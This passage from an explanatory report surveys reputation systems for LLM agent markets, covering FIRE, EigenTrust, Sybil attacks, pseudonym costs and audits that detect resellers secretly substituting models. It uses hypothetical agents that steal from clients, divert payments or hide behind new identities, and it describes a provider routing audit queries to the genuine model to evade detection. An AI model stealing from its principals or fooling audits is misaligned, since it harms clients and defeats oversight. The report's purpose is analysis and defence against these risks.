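FIRE performed well under changing conditions. In the hardest test, agents joined, left and moved, and providers' quality drifted or switched abruptly to a different level. Consumers using FIRE still gained between 4 and 5 units per job, while those using SPORAS did no better than consumers choosing at random. An abrupt switch resembles an operator replacing the language model behind an agent. Ratings in these tests lost half their weight every five rounds, so ratings from before a switch soon counted for little.

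In their 2006 article, Huynh and colleagues assume that all agents report honestly and are willing to share their ratings. They acknowledge that assuming honesty is unrealistic for an open system, and they leave the problem of lying to later work. In their simulation, no agent could forge a good reference, though providers could hide bad ones.

### Checking raters against results

Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis, removes the honesty assumption. It extends a method for judging witnesses that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, had introduced. The method treats reporting as one more service that the delegator can rate:

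1. The delegator receives a rating from a witness or a referee (a client that signed a reference), hires the agent and rates the job itself.
2. If the two ratings differ by less than 0.5, the rater earns a credibility rating of 1 minus the difference. If they differ by 0.5 or more, it earns −1.
3. The delegator averages these credibility ratings with the interaction-trust formula, so recent ones count for more.
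4. It ignores raters whose credibility is zero or below. For the others, it multiplies the weight of each report by the rater's credibility.

For example, if a referee reported +0.9 for a job and the delegator then rates it at +0.7, the referee earns 0.8. If its next report is off by 0.6, it earns −1, which brings its average below zero, and the delegator ignores it. The delegator keeps separate credibility scores for an agent as a witness and as a referee, because an agent may lie more readily in a private answer than in a reference that anyone might read.

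TRAVOS also scores raters by later outcomes. Regret instead compares a witness's report with the delegator's existing opinion of the agent. A delegator with no opinion cannot make this comparison, and it can penalise an accurate witness if the agent has changed since the delegator last used it.

In the witness tests, the share of liars ranged from none to all. Mild liars shifted their ratings by 0.3 to 1.0, and others by 1.0 to 2.0. FIRE outperformed SPORAS at every level of exaggeration and generally kept its utility high. It also coped with witnesses that lied only part of the time (25% or 75%).

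When every witness exaggerated, FIRE's consumers first found good providers, because the exaggeration left the ranking roughly intact. But their own honest ratings of these providers were lower than the inflated reports on the others, so they switched to worse ones. They recovered once they had learned to ignore the witnesses. Universal bad-mouthing did less damage because it lowered all providers' ratings by similar amounts. The test shows little about how FIRE would handle an attack on one rival, because the witnesses did not single out particular providers.

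The referee tests did include favouritism. Each dishonest client had up to four favoured providers and gave them inflated references, and some also underrated all the others. FIRE beat SPORAS in every case except when all clients told extreme lies in both directions, because it then rejected all the references and lost their benefit. Mild lies were harder to detect because many fell within the tolerance of 0.5. Huynh concludes that FIRE performed nearly as well as it did with honest raters, as long as fewer than half the raters were inaccurate.

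New identities are a greater problem. The method gives an unknown rater a credibility of 0.5, but if every rater is unknown, this factor cancels out of the weighted mean and has no effect. Suppose an agent has eight reports of +1 and two of −1, all from witnesses the delegator has never met. Twenty forged reports of +1 from new identities would raise its witness reputation from 0.60 to 0.87. TRAVOS resists this better because it pulls reports from unknown raters towards a neutral value.

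Huynh also tried learning the default credibility from the raters a delegator had already checked. In this test, a separate group of clients issued false references at a rate that varied over time, and new identities replaced 30% of the group each round. The learned default followed the lying rate closely, but it raised consumers' utility only slightly.

### References and witnesses among LLM agents

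Signed references suit LLM agents well. An agent could publish them alongside its card, and ordinary code could verify the signatures before the delegator's language model reads anything. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar portfolio of credentials, issued by other agents. References also remain available after the clients have gone. *A Biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that when many witnesses leave, FIRE must judge an unfamiliar agent mainly by its references. Witnesses could leave often if owners start client agents for one job and then shut them down.

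The main weakness is that the rated agent chooses which references to show. In the invoice example, agent B has eleven good reports and one bad one, which average 0.83 on FIRE's scale. If B leaves out the bad report, its references average 1.00, the same as A's, and the bookkeeping agent can't tell them apart by score. Even an agent that fails half its jobs will collect ten perfect references after about twenty jobs. A delegator could ask for references from a consecutive run of jobs, but someone other than the rated agent would have to number the jobs. Signatures don't reveal omitted reports, and they don't expose a Sybil attack either, since one operator can hold the keys of many clients.

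Clients also have little reason to write a bad reference. Huynh notes that the rated agent can discard it and may retaliate. Good references are easier to obtain, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that the contract for a job could require the client to rate the agent.

Getting witnesses to respond is harder, because they may receive requests long after the job is over. A delegator that finds strangers in a public directory may have no acquaintances to start a referral search with. If it has some, checking four candidates could take up to 248 queries at the article's settings, and each might require a paid call to a language model. A witness may also compete with the delegator and prefer to keep a good supplier to itself.

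In *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, Jurca and Faltings ask why agents should report at all. In their scheme, as Huynh and colleagues describe it, brokers buy reports and sell reputation information, and agents that report incorrectly gradually lose money. The scheme requires a payment system and brokers that the participants trust, and reports can record only whether an agent cooperated or cheated.

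Willingness is much less of a problem inside a team. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) combines each agent's own evidence with testimony from others. Its experiments mostly use five identically configured agents. An agent accepts testimony if it already trusts the witness or if the testimony passes a test for excessive deviation. The method limits the influence of testimony so that it cannot overwhelm first-hand evidence.

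Raters must also agree on what the numbers mean. *Σ-Mem* (2026) describes FIRE, Regret and TRAVOS as mainly statistical or rule-based models over predefined categories of interaction. Open-ended work may not fit such a category. Two language models might honestly rate the same research report at +0.9 and +0.3, and FIRE's credibility check would treat the difference as dishonesty.

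## EigenTrust and the limits of a single global score

In FIRE, each delegator must find its own witnesses, so a delegator with no acquaintances has no one to ask. EigenTrust instead combines everyone's ratings into one score per agent, which a newcomer can look up. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where computers called peers download files directly from one another and some peers distribute fake files.

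EigenTrust treats trust as transitive, so a peer that has received good files from another peer also trusts that peer's opinion of others. Kamvar and colleagues argue that peers who are honest about their files are likely to be honest in their ratings too. Jøsang and Ismail make a similar assumption when they weight each rating by the rater's reputation.

### How trust passes from agent to agent

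Each agent *i* subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with agent *j* from its satisfactory ones to get a local rating, sᵢⱼ. It then sets negative ratings to zero and divides each rating by the total:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Suppose a delegator has had 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones from one agent, 3 good ones from another, and 1 good and 4 bad from a third. The local ratings are 6, 3 and −3, so the normalised ratings are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

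EigenTrust normalises each agent's ratings so that they sum to one, however many it submits. Without this limit, a liar could rate an ally at a million. But normalising also loses information. An agent with a bad record gets zero, the same as a stranger, and a delegator that has met only mediocre agents still gives them all of its trust.

EigenTrust weights each rating by the score of the agent that gave it. Those scores depend on other ratings in turn, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Let *C* be the table of normalised ratings, with one row per rater, and let *t* be the list of scores, which add up to 1. In each round, every agent passes its whole score to the agents it trusts, in proportion to its ratings:

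t(new) = Cᵀ t(old)

The superscript T swaps rows and columns, so each agent's new score is the sum of what it receives. The final scores form the principal eigenvector of Cᵀ, which gives the algorithm its name. If a visitor kept moving from one agent to another that it trusts, chosen in proportion to its ratings, each agent's score would be the share of time the visitor spent there. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way, using links instead of ratings.

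The visitor could get stuck in a group of agents that trust only one another. EigenTrust therefore sends the visitor back, with probability *a* at each step, to a pre-trusted peer, meaning one that the network's designers consider honest from the start:

t(new) = (1 − a)Cᵀ t(old) + a p

Here *p* is a set of trust values that add up to one across the pre-trusted peers and are zero for everyone else. If an agent hasn't rated anyone positively, its score also passes to the pre-trusted peers. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

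The peers can compute EigenTrust scores without a central server. A hash function assigns several other peers to compute each peer's score, and anyone who needs the score takes the majority answer. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a collective with more than 40% of the peers could corrupt this vote.

### A four-agent example

Suppose agent A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to X, which once did a small job for A. B trusts only A. One operator runs X and Y, which trust only each other.

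Without pre-trusted peers, all four agents start at 0.25. In each round A passes a tenth of its score to X, and X and Y pass nothing back to A or B. The combined share of A and B falls from 0.50 to 0.17 after 20 rounds and to 0.003 after 100. Eventually X and Y hold all the trust, although the only honest rating either received was A's 10% for X.

Now let A and B be pre-trusted, with *a* = 0.2. Once the scores settle, they satisfy

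A = 0.8B + 0.1 and B = 0.8 × 0.9A + 0.1

which gives A = 0.42 and B = 0.41 and leaves 0.17 for X and Y together. In each round the pair receives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.034 from A and loses a fifth of its total to the pre-trusted peers. These amounts balance at 0.17.

| Setting | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted peers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B pre-trusted | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
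| A, B and X pre-trusted | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A and B pre-trusted, no Y, X trusts A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | – |

Adding a hundred more false identities behind X would not raise the group's 17%, because the group's only outside trust comes from A's rating. But a single false identity does raise X's own score. X scores 0.09 with Y, compared with 0.04 if it had no Y and gave its trust to A. In a larger network, that increase could lift X above honest agents.

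A higher *a* gives more protection. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the pair's share from 32% to 5%. But a higher *a* also makes the scores depend more on the choice of pre-trusted peers and less on anyone's record. If the designers mistakenly include X among those peers, the pair holds 45%. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's own designers, and leave better methods of choosing them to later research.

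### What the file-sharing simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues' main simulations had 60 ordinary honest peers, 3 pre-trusted ones and a varying number of malicious ones. The setup favoured the malicious peers by letting them connect to the best-connected peers and answer many queries. Honest peers supplied a fake file by mistake 5% of the time.

In EigenTrust, downloaders chose among the peers offering a file with probabilities proportional to their scores. They also kept a 10% chance of trying a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a record. When downloaders in a test network of 20 honest peers always chose the highest score, one peer ended up with far more than its share of the downloads. It was a different peer in each run, which suggests that early luck decided the winner. A market in which every delegator hires the top-scoring agent could have the same problem.

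In tests of malicious collectives, the malicious peers supplied only fakes and formed a ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. When these malicious peers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. The system also performed well when malicious peers were in the majority, up to the 70% maximum tested. These tests assumed that the network computed the scores correctly, despite the weakness in the majority vote. Without pre-trusted peers, the ring greatly increased its members' scores.

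In a network of 53 honest and 20 malicious peers, the malicious ones camouflaged themselves by supplying some good files to earn trust. They did the most damage when half of their files were good, making 28% of all downloads fake.

Some malicious peers, called spies, supplied only good files, earned high scores, and gave all their trust to other malicious peers that supplied only fakes. With 40 malicious peers out of 103, the attackers needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, while camouflage required more than 1,000. Spies exploit transitive trust directly, because they rate dishonestly but supply good files that never reveal that they are malicious.

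The article also discusses two attacks without simulating them. In the first, an attacker with thousands of identities could use each one for a single fake upload and then discard it. These identities would take over the 10% of downloads meant for newcomers and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues propose requiring each newcomer to solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but this would also shut out honest LLM agents. In the second attack, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests and behaves well otherwise. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address this. An invoice agent that diverted one payment in a hundred would likewise keep an excellent score.

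A single score suits file sharing because every peer offers the same kind of service. Among LLM agents, agent D's translation record would also determine its score for invoice work, which it has no record of doing. *TrustFlow* (2026) adapts EigenTrust by giving each agent a separate score for each topic and letting trust pass only within relevant topics. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that EigenTrust also assumes fairly stable identities and does not directly address an operator replacing an agent's code.

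### Why a network cannot tell its members apart

In EigenTrust, an entry test is meant to keep false identities rare. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether any such test can work without a central authority to vouch that each party has exactly one identity.

Douceur's model is generous to the defenders. Every message arrives, nobody can block the network, and encryption works. Even so, a party sees only messages from remote identities, and two identities can prove that they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. For example, a delegator could make every identity solve its own computational puzzle within a minute. Douceur proves four results about such tests:

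1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ identities. If the operator of agent A has forty times the computing power of the smallest honest client, it can pass as forty clients.
2. If the tests do not all take place at the same time, one attacker can create any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.
3. If a participant accepts any newcomer that *q* accepted identities vouch for, then *q* attackers can vouch for any number of false ones. A single attacker with enough resources can do the same.
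4. If honest participants test newcomers at different times and accept vouching, even the weakest attacker can multiply itself. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, it can show a different identity to each group of ten and obtain 100 accepted identities.

Without an authority, a system can keep identities distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They look even less realistic for LLM agents, whose operators range from individuals to companies with their own data centres.

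The authority can be implicit. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identifies machines by their internet addresses and so depends on the body that allocates those addresses. Agent directories rely on web domains and cryptographic keys in a similar way, but one operator can hold many domains or keys.

### Why symmetric scores fail

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can make false identities useless. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and ignores who the agents are, so swapping two agents' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else. Basic PageRank is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers.

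The proof needs only one attack. Suppose a mediocre agent M competes in a market where agent B has the highest score.

1. M's operator creates a false copy of every agent in the market, including B.
2. It has the copies rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The ratings now form two identical, unconnected halves.
3. Swapping every agent with its copy leaves the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric function must give B and its copy the same score.
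4. M's operator now controls an identity that ties for first place, although M itself ranked below B.

A delegator that breaks ties at random would hire the false B half the time. The attacker did no work for anyone and needed no ratings from honest agents. The attack would require many copies in a large market, but Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, presents a stronger version of the theorem, which states that no symmetric function is safe in this sense even if the attacker can add only one identity.

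Pre-trusted peers make EigenTrust asymmetric and defeat the copying attack, because the copied half receives no trust from them. But the theorem does not imply that every asymmetric function is safe. Y more than doubled X's score in the four-agent example, and Prost accordingly lists EigenTrust as limited by its pre-trusted peers but not Sybil-proof.

### Measuring trust from the delegator's own position

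Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. These functions start from a fixed agent, such as the delegator, and score others by the paths of trust leading to them. Roughly, lengthening a path must not raise its value, and splitting a path into several must not raise their combined value.

Maximum flow meets these conditions. It treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the delegator. If A is the delegator in the four-agent example, B scores 0.9 and X scores 0.1, with or without Y. No matter how many identities X's operator creates, trust can reach them only through A's 0.1 link. *Anduin* (2026) applies maximum flow to payments between agents, so a provider's score cannot exceed what the buyer has paid providers it already knows.

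This stops an agent from raising its score through a Sybil attack, but not from raising its rank. Suppose a delegator gives 5 units of trust to V and 3 to W, and V gives 5 to W. V scores 5 and W scores 8. V can then split into two identities, one that receives the delegator's trust and another that rates W, with no link between them. W's score drops to 3, so V overtakes it while still scoring 5. Loiseau therefore classes maximum flow as safe in value but not in rank. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) calls it safe in both respects, but defines an attack as adding identities and links, which excludes attacks like V's that remove a link to a rival.

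PathRank ranks agents by their shortest path from the delegator, where stronger trust makes a link shorter. Loiseau lists it as safe in both value and rank. If an agent ranks above another agent V, its shortest path must avoid V, so V cannot lengthen it. But PathRank uses only the best path, so an agent that ten trusted clients recommend may rank no higher than one with a single equally good recommendation.

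Stannat and colleagues also point out that a safe score for each identity does not limit the attacker's total gain. Under maximum flow, Y also scores 0.1, and so would a thousand more identities behind X. A delegator that always hires the top scorer would still choose B. But if it picked agents with probability proportional to their scores, as EigenTrust's downloaders did, those thousand identities would leave B with less than a 1% chance of being chosen.

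Stannat and colleagues compare what all of an attacker's identities gain with the honest work the attacker put in. Seuken and Parkes had earlier argued that attackers can gain without limit from any score that meets three reasonable requirements: it rewards every agent that a path of trust reaches, and it doesn't depend on unconnected agents or on agents' names. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof left out the work that earned the attacker its first link. Once they counted that work, the result no longer held, and they set out stricter requirements that keep the gain within a fixed multiple of the work.

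Personal scores also lack EigenTrust's main convenience. Each delegator needs its own calculation, and a delegator that has rated nobody has no outgoing trust, so every agent scores zero for it.

### AgentRank-UC: adding a record of competence

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, return to a global score for LLM agents. Their algorithm, AgentRank-UC, computes one score from how often agents call one another (usage) and another from how well those calls turn out (competence). Callers send a central indexer regular totals of their calls, successes, quality ratings, delays, costs and risks. The usage score *x* follows EigenTrust's formula in different notation:

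x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v

Here *P* holds the share of each caller's calls that go to every other agent, and *v* corresponds to *p*. The competence score *y* uses the same formula but weights calls by their results. The final score is proportional to xᵐy¹⁻ᵐ, where *m* sets the relative weight of *x* and *y*, so an agent that is popular but poor at its work loses rank.

In one simulation, a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents inflated their usage by calling one another. It ran for 36 rounds, and from the sixth round on, the published ranking influenced whom agents called. The table shows the clique's final share of the total score and the true success rate of the ten highest-ranked agents outside the clique. The ranges cover three types of task.

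| Ranking rule | Clique's share of total score | True success rate of top ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% | 77–83% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% | 81–85% |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 82–86% |
| Observed success rate | 6–7% | 87–88% |

AgentRank-UC cut the clique's share by about a quarter compared with usage alone, but leaving out usage worked better, and a plain record of successes did best. Krishanamachari and Rajesh treat that record as an ideal benchmark, because calls in the simulation were plentiful and an agent performed equally well for every caller.

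The simulated clique's members also made extra calls but reported the results truthfully, so the outcomes reflected their real abilities. In practice, callers report the outcomes, so a clique could easily inflate its observed success rate by claiming that every internal call succeeded. This is a practical concern because Sybil raters have already appeared in the live ERC-8004 registry. The proposal relies on signed reports and random audits of 1–5% of caller–agent pairs to catch false claims.

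The mathematical guarantee against cliques is weak. It limits a clique's usage score to α + (1 − α) times its share of *v*. With α = 0.85, a common setting for PageRank, and *v* spread evenly, ten colluders among 100 agents could hold up to 86.5% of the total usage score if everyone called them. The guarantee for the combined score only rules out the clique capturing all of it, and it assumes that collusion leaves the competence data unchanged.

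The even spread of *v*, which the simulations used by default, gives some visibility to newcomers but also to false identities. Even if no honest agent ever calls the clique, its usage score equals its share of the population. An operator that added 900 false identities to a market of 100 honest agents would therefore hold 90% of the usage score. Under EigenTrust, the same isolated group would score zero, because *p* gives it nothing. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger share of *v*, which would again require someone to decide which identities belong to separate parties.

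## New identities, replaced models and the cost of entry

An agent can escape a bad record by registering under a new name. Under the Beta system, an agent with 3 good outcomes and 9 bad ones scores 4/14, or 0.29. If it registers again, it scores 0.5, which would otherwise take six more good outcomes in a row. SPORAS removes this incentive by starting every newcomer at the lowest score, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proved that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable while names are free.

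### A game in which players can change names

In their game, many players meet in random pairs each period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. At the end of each period, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the history of every name, but a player can take a new name at no cost and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

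If names were permanent, players could sustain cooperation by cheating only those who had broken the rules in the previous period. When new names are free, a cheater can escape this punishment by taking one. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating forever after anyone cheats, but a single mistake would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick assume that mistakes happen, for example when a dropped connection looks like bad faith.

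The arrangement that survives is called "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, who cheat them some of the time, and players of equal standing cooperate with each other. A veteran who cheats another veteran must then either keep the same name and be punished by everyone, or take a new name and be treated as a newcomer again.

How harsh must the dues be? Suppose α = 0.1, mistakes are very rare, and veterans cheat newcomers with probability *q*. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1, because it gets 2 instead of 1. It has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, when it returns as a newcomer. Nine times out of ten it then meets a veteran, and it loses 2 if that veteran cheats it. One time in ten it meets another newcomer, and it misses the extra 1 that it could have taken as a veteran. The expected loss is

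0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q

The loss must be at least 1, so veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. This lowers the average payoff from 1.00 to about 0.95 per period.

The dues must be higher when players leave sooner, because a cheater may leave before incurring them. At α = 0.25, veterans must cheat newcomers 76% of the time, and the average payoff falls to 0.86. At α = 0.4, a cheater's expected loss is only 0.96 even if veterans always cheat newcomers. An operator that plans to trade for only a few weeks is therefore very hard to deter this way.

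The proof that no arrangement does much better starts from the requirement that veterans receive a high enough average payoff, relative to newcomers, to make cheating and renaming unprofitable. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to cheat newcomers, since each such act destroys only one unit of value and moves the rest from the newcomer to the veteran. Restricting this to periods that follow someone's cheating would rarely spare newcomers in a large market, because someone makes a mistake in almost every period. As mistakes become rare and the population grows, the best possible average payoff approaches 1 − α/(2 − α), which the dues already achieve.

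In real markets, dues take milder forms. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and new traders of game cards who must send their card first. By their reasoning, a discount is better than a period of low-stakes jobs, because the client gains what the newcomer gives up. But their players do not differ in skill, so the game leaves out the value of what a client learns about an unknown agent from a trial job.

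### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

In the game, an agent always gains 1 by cheating. An invoice agent's gain depends on how much money clients let it handle. Suppose newcomers earn $15 less per batch of invoices than established agents do. If an agent can steal $300 and start again under a new identity, the lower rate must last for at least 20 batches to deter it. If it can steal $3,000, the lower rate must last for at least 200 batches, and honest newcomers must accept it for that long too.

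*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose business grows with its reputation. In each period, the agent can either earn a fee *f* on every unit of business or take a share θ of everything entrusted to it and restart with a poor reputation. The agent discounts future income by a factor of β per period.

Their baseline values are f = 0.06 and θ = 0.7, and restarting costs 0.05. Suppose that β = 0.9 and that reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent's volume of business stays constant. At a volume of 1, honest work is worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.60, while theft is worth 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, ignoring the small income that the restarted agent will earn. At a volume of 0.2, honest work is worth 0.12 and theft only 0.09, so the agent stays honest while it is small and cheats once it is well established.

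More generally, when reputation changes slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β). At β = 0.95, the fees on each unit of business are worth 1.20, which is more than θ, so a better reputation makes the agent safer. A delegator therefore has to compare what the agent could steal with what the agent expects to earn by staying honest, and cannot rely on a long, clean record alone.

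A cheating agent is sometimes better off keeping its old name than taking a new one. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when the agent could keep its old name with a damaged score, because part of its long record survived. A scoring rule has this weakness if it barely lowers an agent's score for one serious theft among hundreds of good jobs.

### Who pays for each remedy

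An entry fee replaces the dues with a payment for each new name. It needs no judge, but honest participants pay it too, and one fee cannot suit both rich and poor. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, α is 0.1 and wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to outweigh a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player expects to earn only 10 during its stay, so it never joins. Among LLM agents, a fee high enough to deter a large company from cheating would probably shut out individual developers.

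Honest agents get a forfeitable deposit back and lose only the use of the money in the meantime. Suppose the agent in the earlier example must deposit 10% of the value it handles, and locking up that money costs it 3% of the deposit per period. At a volume of 1, theft is now worth 0.55 and honest work 0.57, so the agent stays honest. The deposit can be much smaller than the possible theft because an agent that steals also loses its future fees.

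Deposits require someone to decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees partly because fees don't require this. If clients notice only one theft in four, the deposit must be four times as large as if they noticed every theft to impose the same expected loss. Gatta and colleagues found that larger deposits reduce the effort honest agents put into their work, because the cost of the deposit makes extra business less profitable.

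Friedman and Resnick prefer a free identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs a new pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic blind signature. Participants then refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks such an identifier. Honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they build a reputation, and the entry fee's bias against poor players disappears. However, everyone must prove who they are to the intermediary, and a cheater can still borrow other people's identities. One company may also have good reasons to run hundreds of agents, so the limit would have to apply to operators rather than agents.

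Vouching shifts some of the burden of entry to existing members. Prost proposes a publishing network in which members put a stake behind the newcomers they vouch for, and newcomers also serve a probation period.

Finally, a credential can tie an agent to a legal owner, whom clients can sue or exclude. BAID, the identity scheme in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, links an agent to a user or institution whose identity has passed a privacy-preserving check. Gatta and colleagues point out that blockchain registries such as ERC-8004 supply a transferable identity within the protocol but don't link it to an accountable party. Legal credentials require operators to complete paperwork and give up anonymity, and they deter little where setting up a new company is cheap.

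The Agent Name Service (ANS), now a Linux Foundation project, uses the internet's domain-name system to identify agents. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) claims that ANS lets any business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether the owner or software has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, a domain-name company that contributed to the standard, so this is a vendor's claim.

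### The same name with a different model behind it

All of these remedies are meant to keep each party under one name. But an LLM agent can keep the same name and owner while its model, prompt or tools change. Suppose an agent has 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, for a Beta score of 0.89. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds in only 60% of jobs. If the system does not discount old outcomes, the expected score takes another 47 jobs to fall to 0.80.

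There is good evidence that sellers of model access make such switches without telling customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that 187 research papers had used them. They audited 24 model endpoints from three of the services, using a fingerprinting method that estimates which model wrote a response. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The three services may not be representative of the other 14, and a fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence. An agent's operator could also be deceived if it buys model access from such a reseller.

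Substitution is harder to detect when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this:

1. The auditor collects the provider's responses and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each one is.
2. It adjusts for honest differences in settings, such as how randomly the model picks words. These differences tend to shift all the responses together.
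3. It counts the responses that are still highly improbable, and flags the provider if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

The researchers simulated audits of 200 requests in which a substitute model answered 10% of the requests. API-TAIL flagged at least 69% of these audits in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting. It wrongly flagged at most 7% of audits for each of 26 honest endpoints. Two earlier tests, calibrated to allow for the same honest differences, detected no substitutions in the main comparison. However, when requests used the provider's default settings, API-TAIL never flagged one of the substitutes, an older version of the advertised model served from its developer's own platform.

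The method requires a copy of the advertised model, so it works only for models whose weights are public. *KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a reseller's answers with the official service's on questions that the official model answers consistently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could cheat by recognising unusual audit queries and sending them to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues stress that, even without such evasion, passing once doesn't establish that later requests will reach the same model.

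Under A2A, a delegator does not learn which model an agent uses, so it has no advertised model to test against. It also sees finished work, which may have passed through several tools, rather than the model's raw text. API-TAIL treats a provider's default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, as a legitimate difference in settings. But for an agent, a new system prompt could be the change that matters most, for example if it tells the agent to skip difficult invoices.

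Agents can also lose their system prompts by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that when agents' software stopped supplying the prompt, they could revert to the underlying model's default identity, sometimes without any visible sign in their behaviour.

### Good names for sale

An agent can also be sold. In Sine's example, a supplier buys a procurement agent, keeps its name, domain and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products, and the agent's customers see no difference.

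Economists studied this problem in firms long before LLM agents existed. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. When clients cannot see changes of ownership, an active market for names develops. There is no equilibrium in which only good providers buy good names, because if clients could count on every good name having a good owner, a bad provider would have much to gain by buying one. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a later model and again finds that better providers do not separate themselves from worse ones through the names they buy.

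Selling names may also do some good. An owner about to retire has little reason to protect a name it will soon abandon. Friedman and Resnick describe another of Tadelis's models, in which the chance to sell the name privately keeps the owner honest until it leaves. But Filipovich (2000) examined several theoretical economies and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. Delegators are safer if they treat a sold agent as a newcomer whenever they can detect the sale.

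### What a record should belong to

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, a 2026 proposal, treats an agent as the same one after its model, software framework and server have all changed, provided that its identity, memory and code carry over and an authorised party approves the successor. This definition suits a user who wants a personal assistant to remember past conversations, but a delegator can't rely on it to predict error rates, because the new model may be worse at the job.

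A record could instead belong to the operator, to a particular model version, or to a single running instance of an agent. Each choice leaves a different opening:

| Record belongs to | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Earn a good record with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap one, or sell the whole business |
| Model version | Run a reputable model with a dishonest prompt, or damage rivals that use the same model by misusing it |
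| Running instance | Shut the instance down after a theft and start another |

Records for single instances also contain little evidence, so nearly every agent would look like a newcomer and pay a newcomer's dues.

The distinction between honesty and ability suggests keeping two records. Evidence of theft or deception should stay on the operator's record through every software change, because the operator decides whether to cheat. Evidence of skill should be recorded for the specific combination of model, prompt and tools, which largely determines how well an honest agent works.

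BAID could support such a split. It computes an agent's identifier from the responsible user, the program and a summary of the configuration, which can cover the model's weights, the prompt template and the tool permissions. Each update adds a signed entry to a chain, so a delegator can see that something has changed and discount older results. If the delegator counts the 100 outcomes in the earlier example at a tenth of their weight, the agent's score starts at 0.83 and is expected to fall below 0.80 after about two jobs instead of 47.

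Discounting creates a loophole, because an agent with a bad record could announce a trivial update so that its failures count less. For example, 3 good outcomes and 9 bad ones give a score of 0.29 at full weight and 0.41 at a tenth of that weight. A delegator can close this loophole by not letting an update raise a score until new results come in.

The scheme also depends on what operators can prove. In tests of a BAID prototype, generating a proof took from about 39 seconds to more than three minutes, depending mainly on the amount of data, while checking one took about 70 milliseconds. BAID therefore reserves the strongest proofs for disputes. An operator that rents a closed model cannot summarise its weights, so the provider could replace the model without changing the identifier. A summary of the prompt template shows which prompt the operator registered, but not whether the software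 gave it to the model on a given job.

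## ERC-8004: a public registry of agent ratings in use

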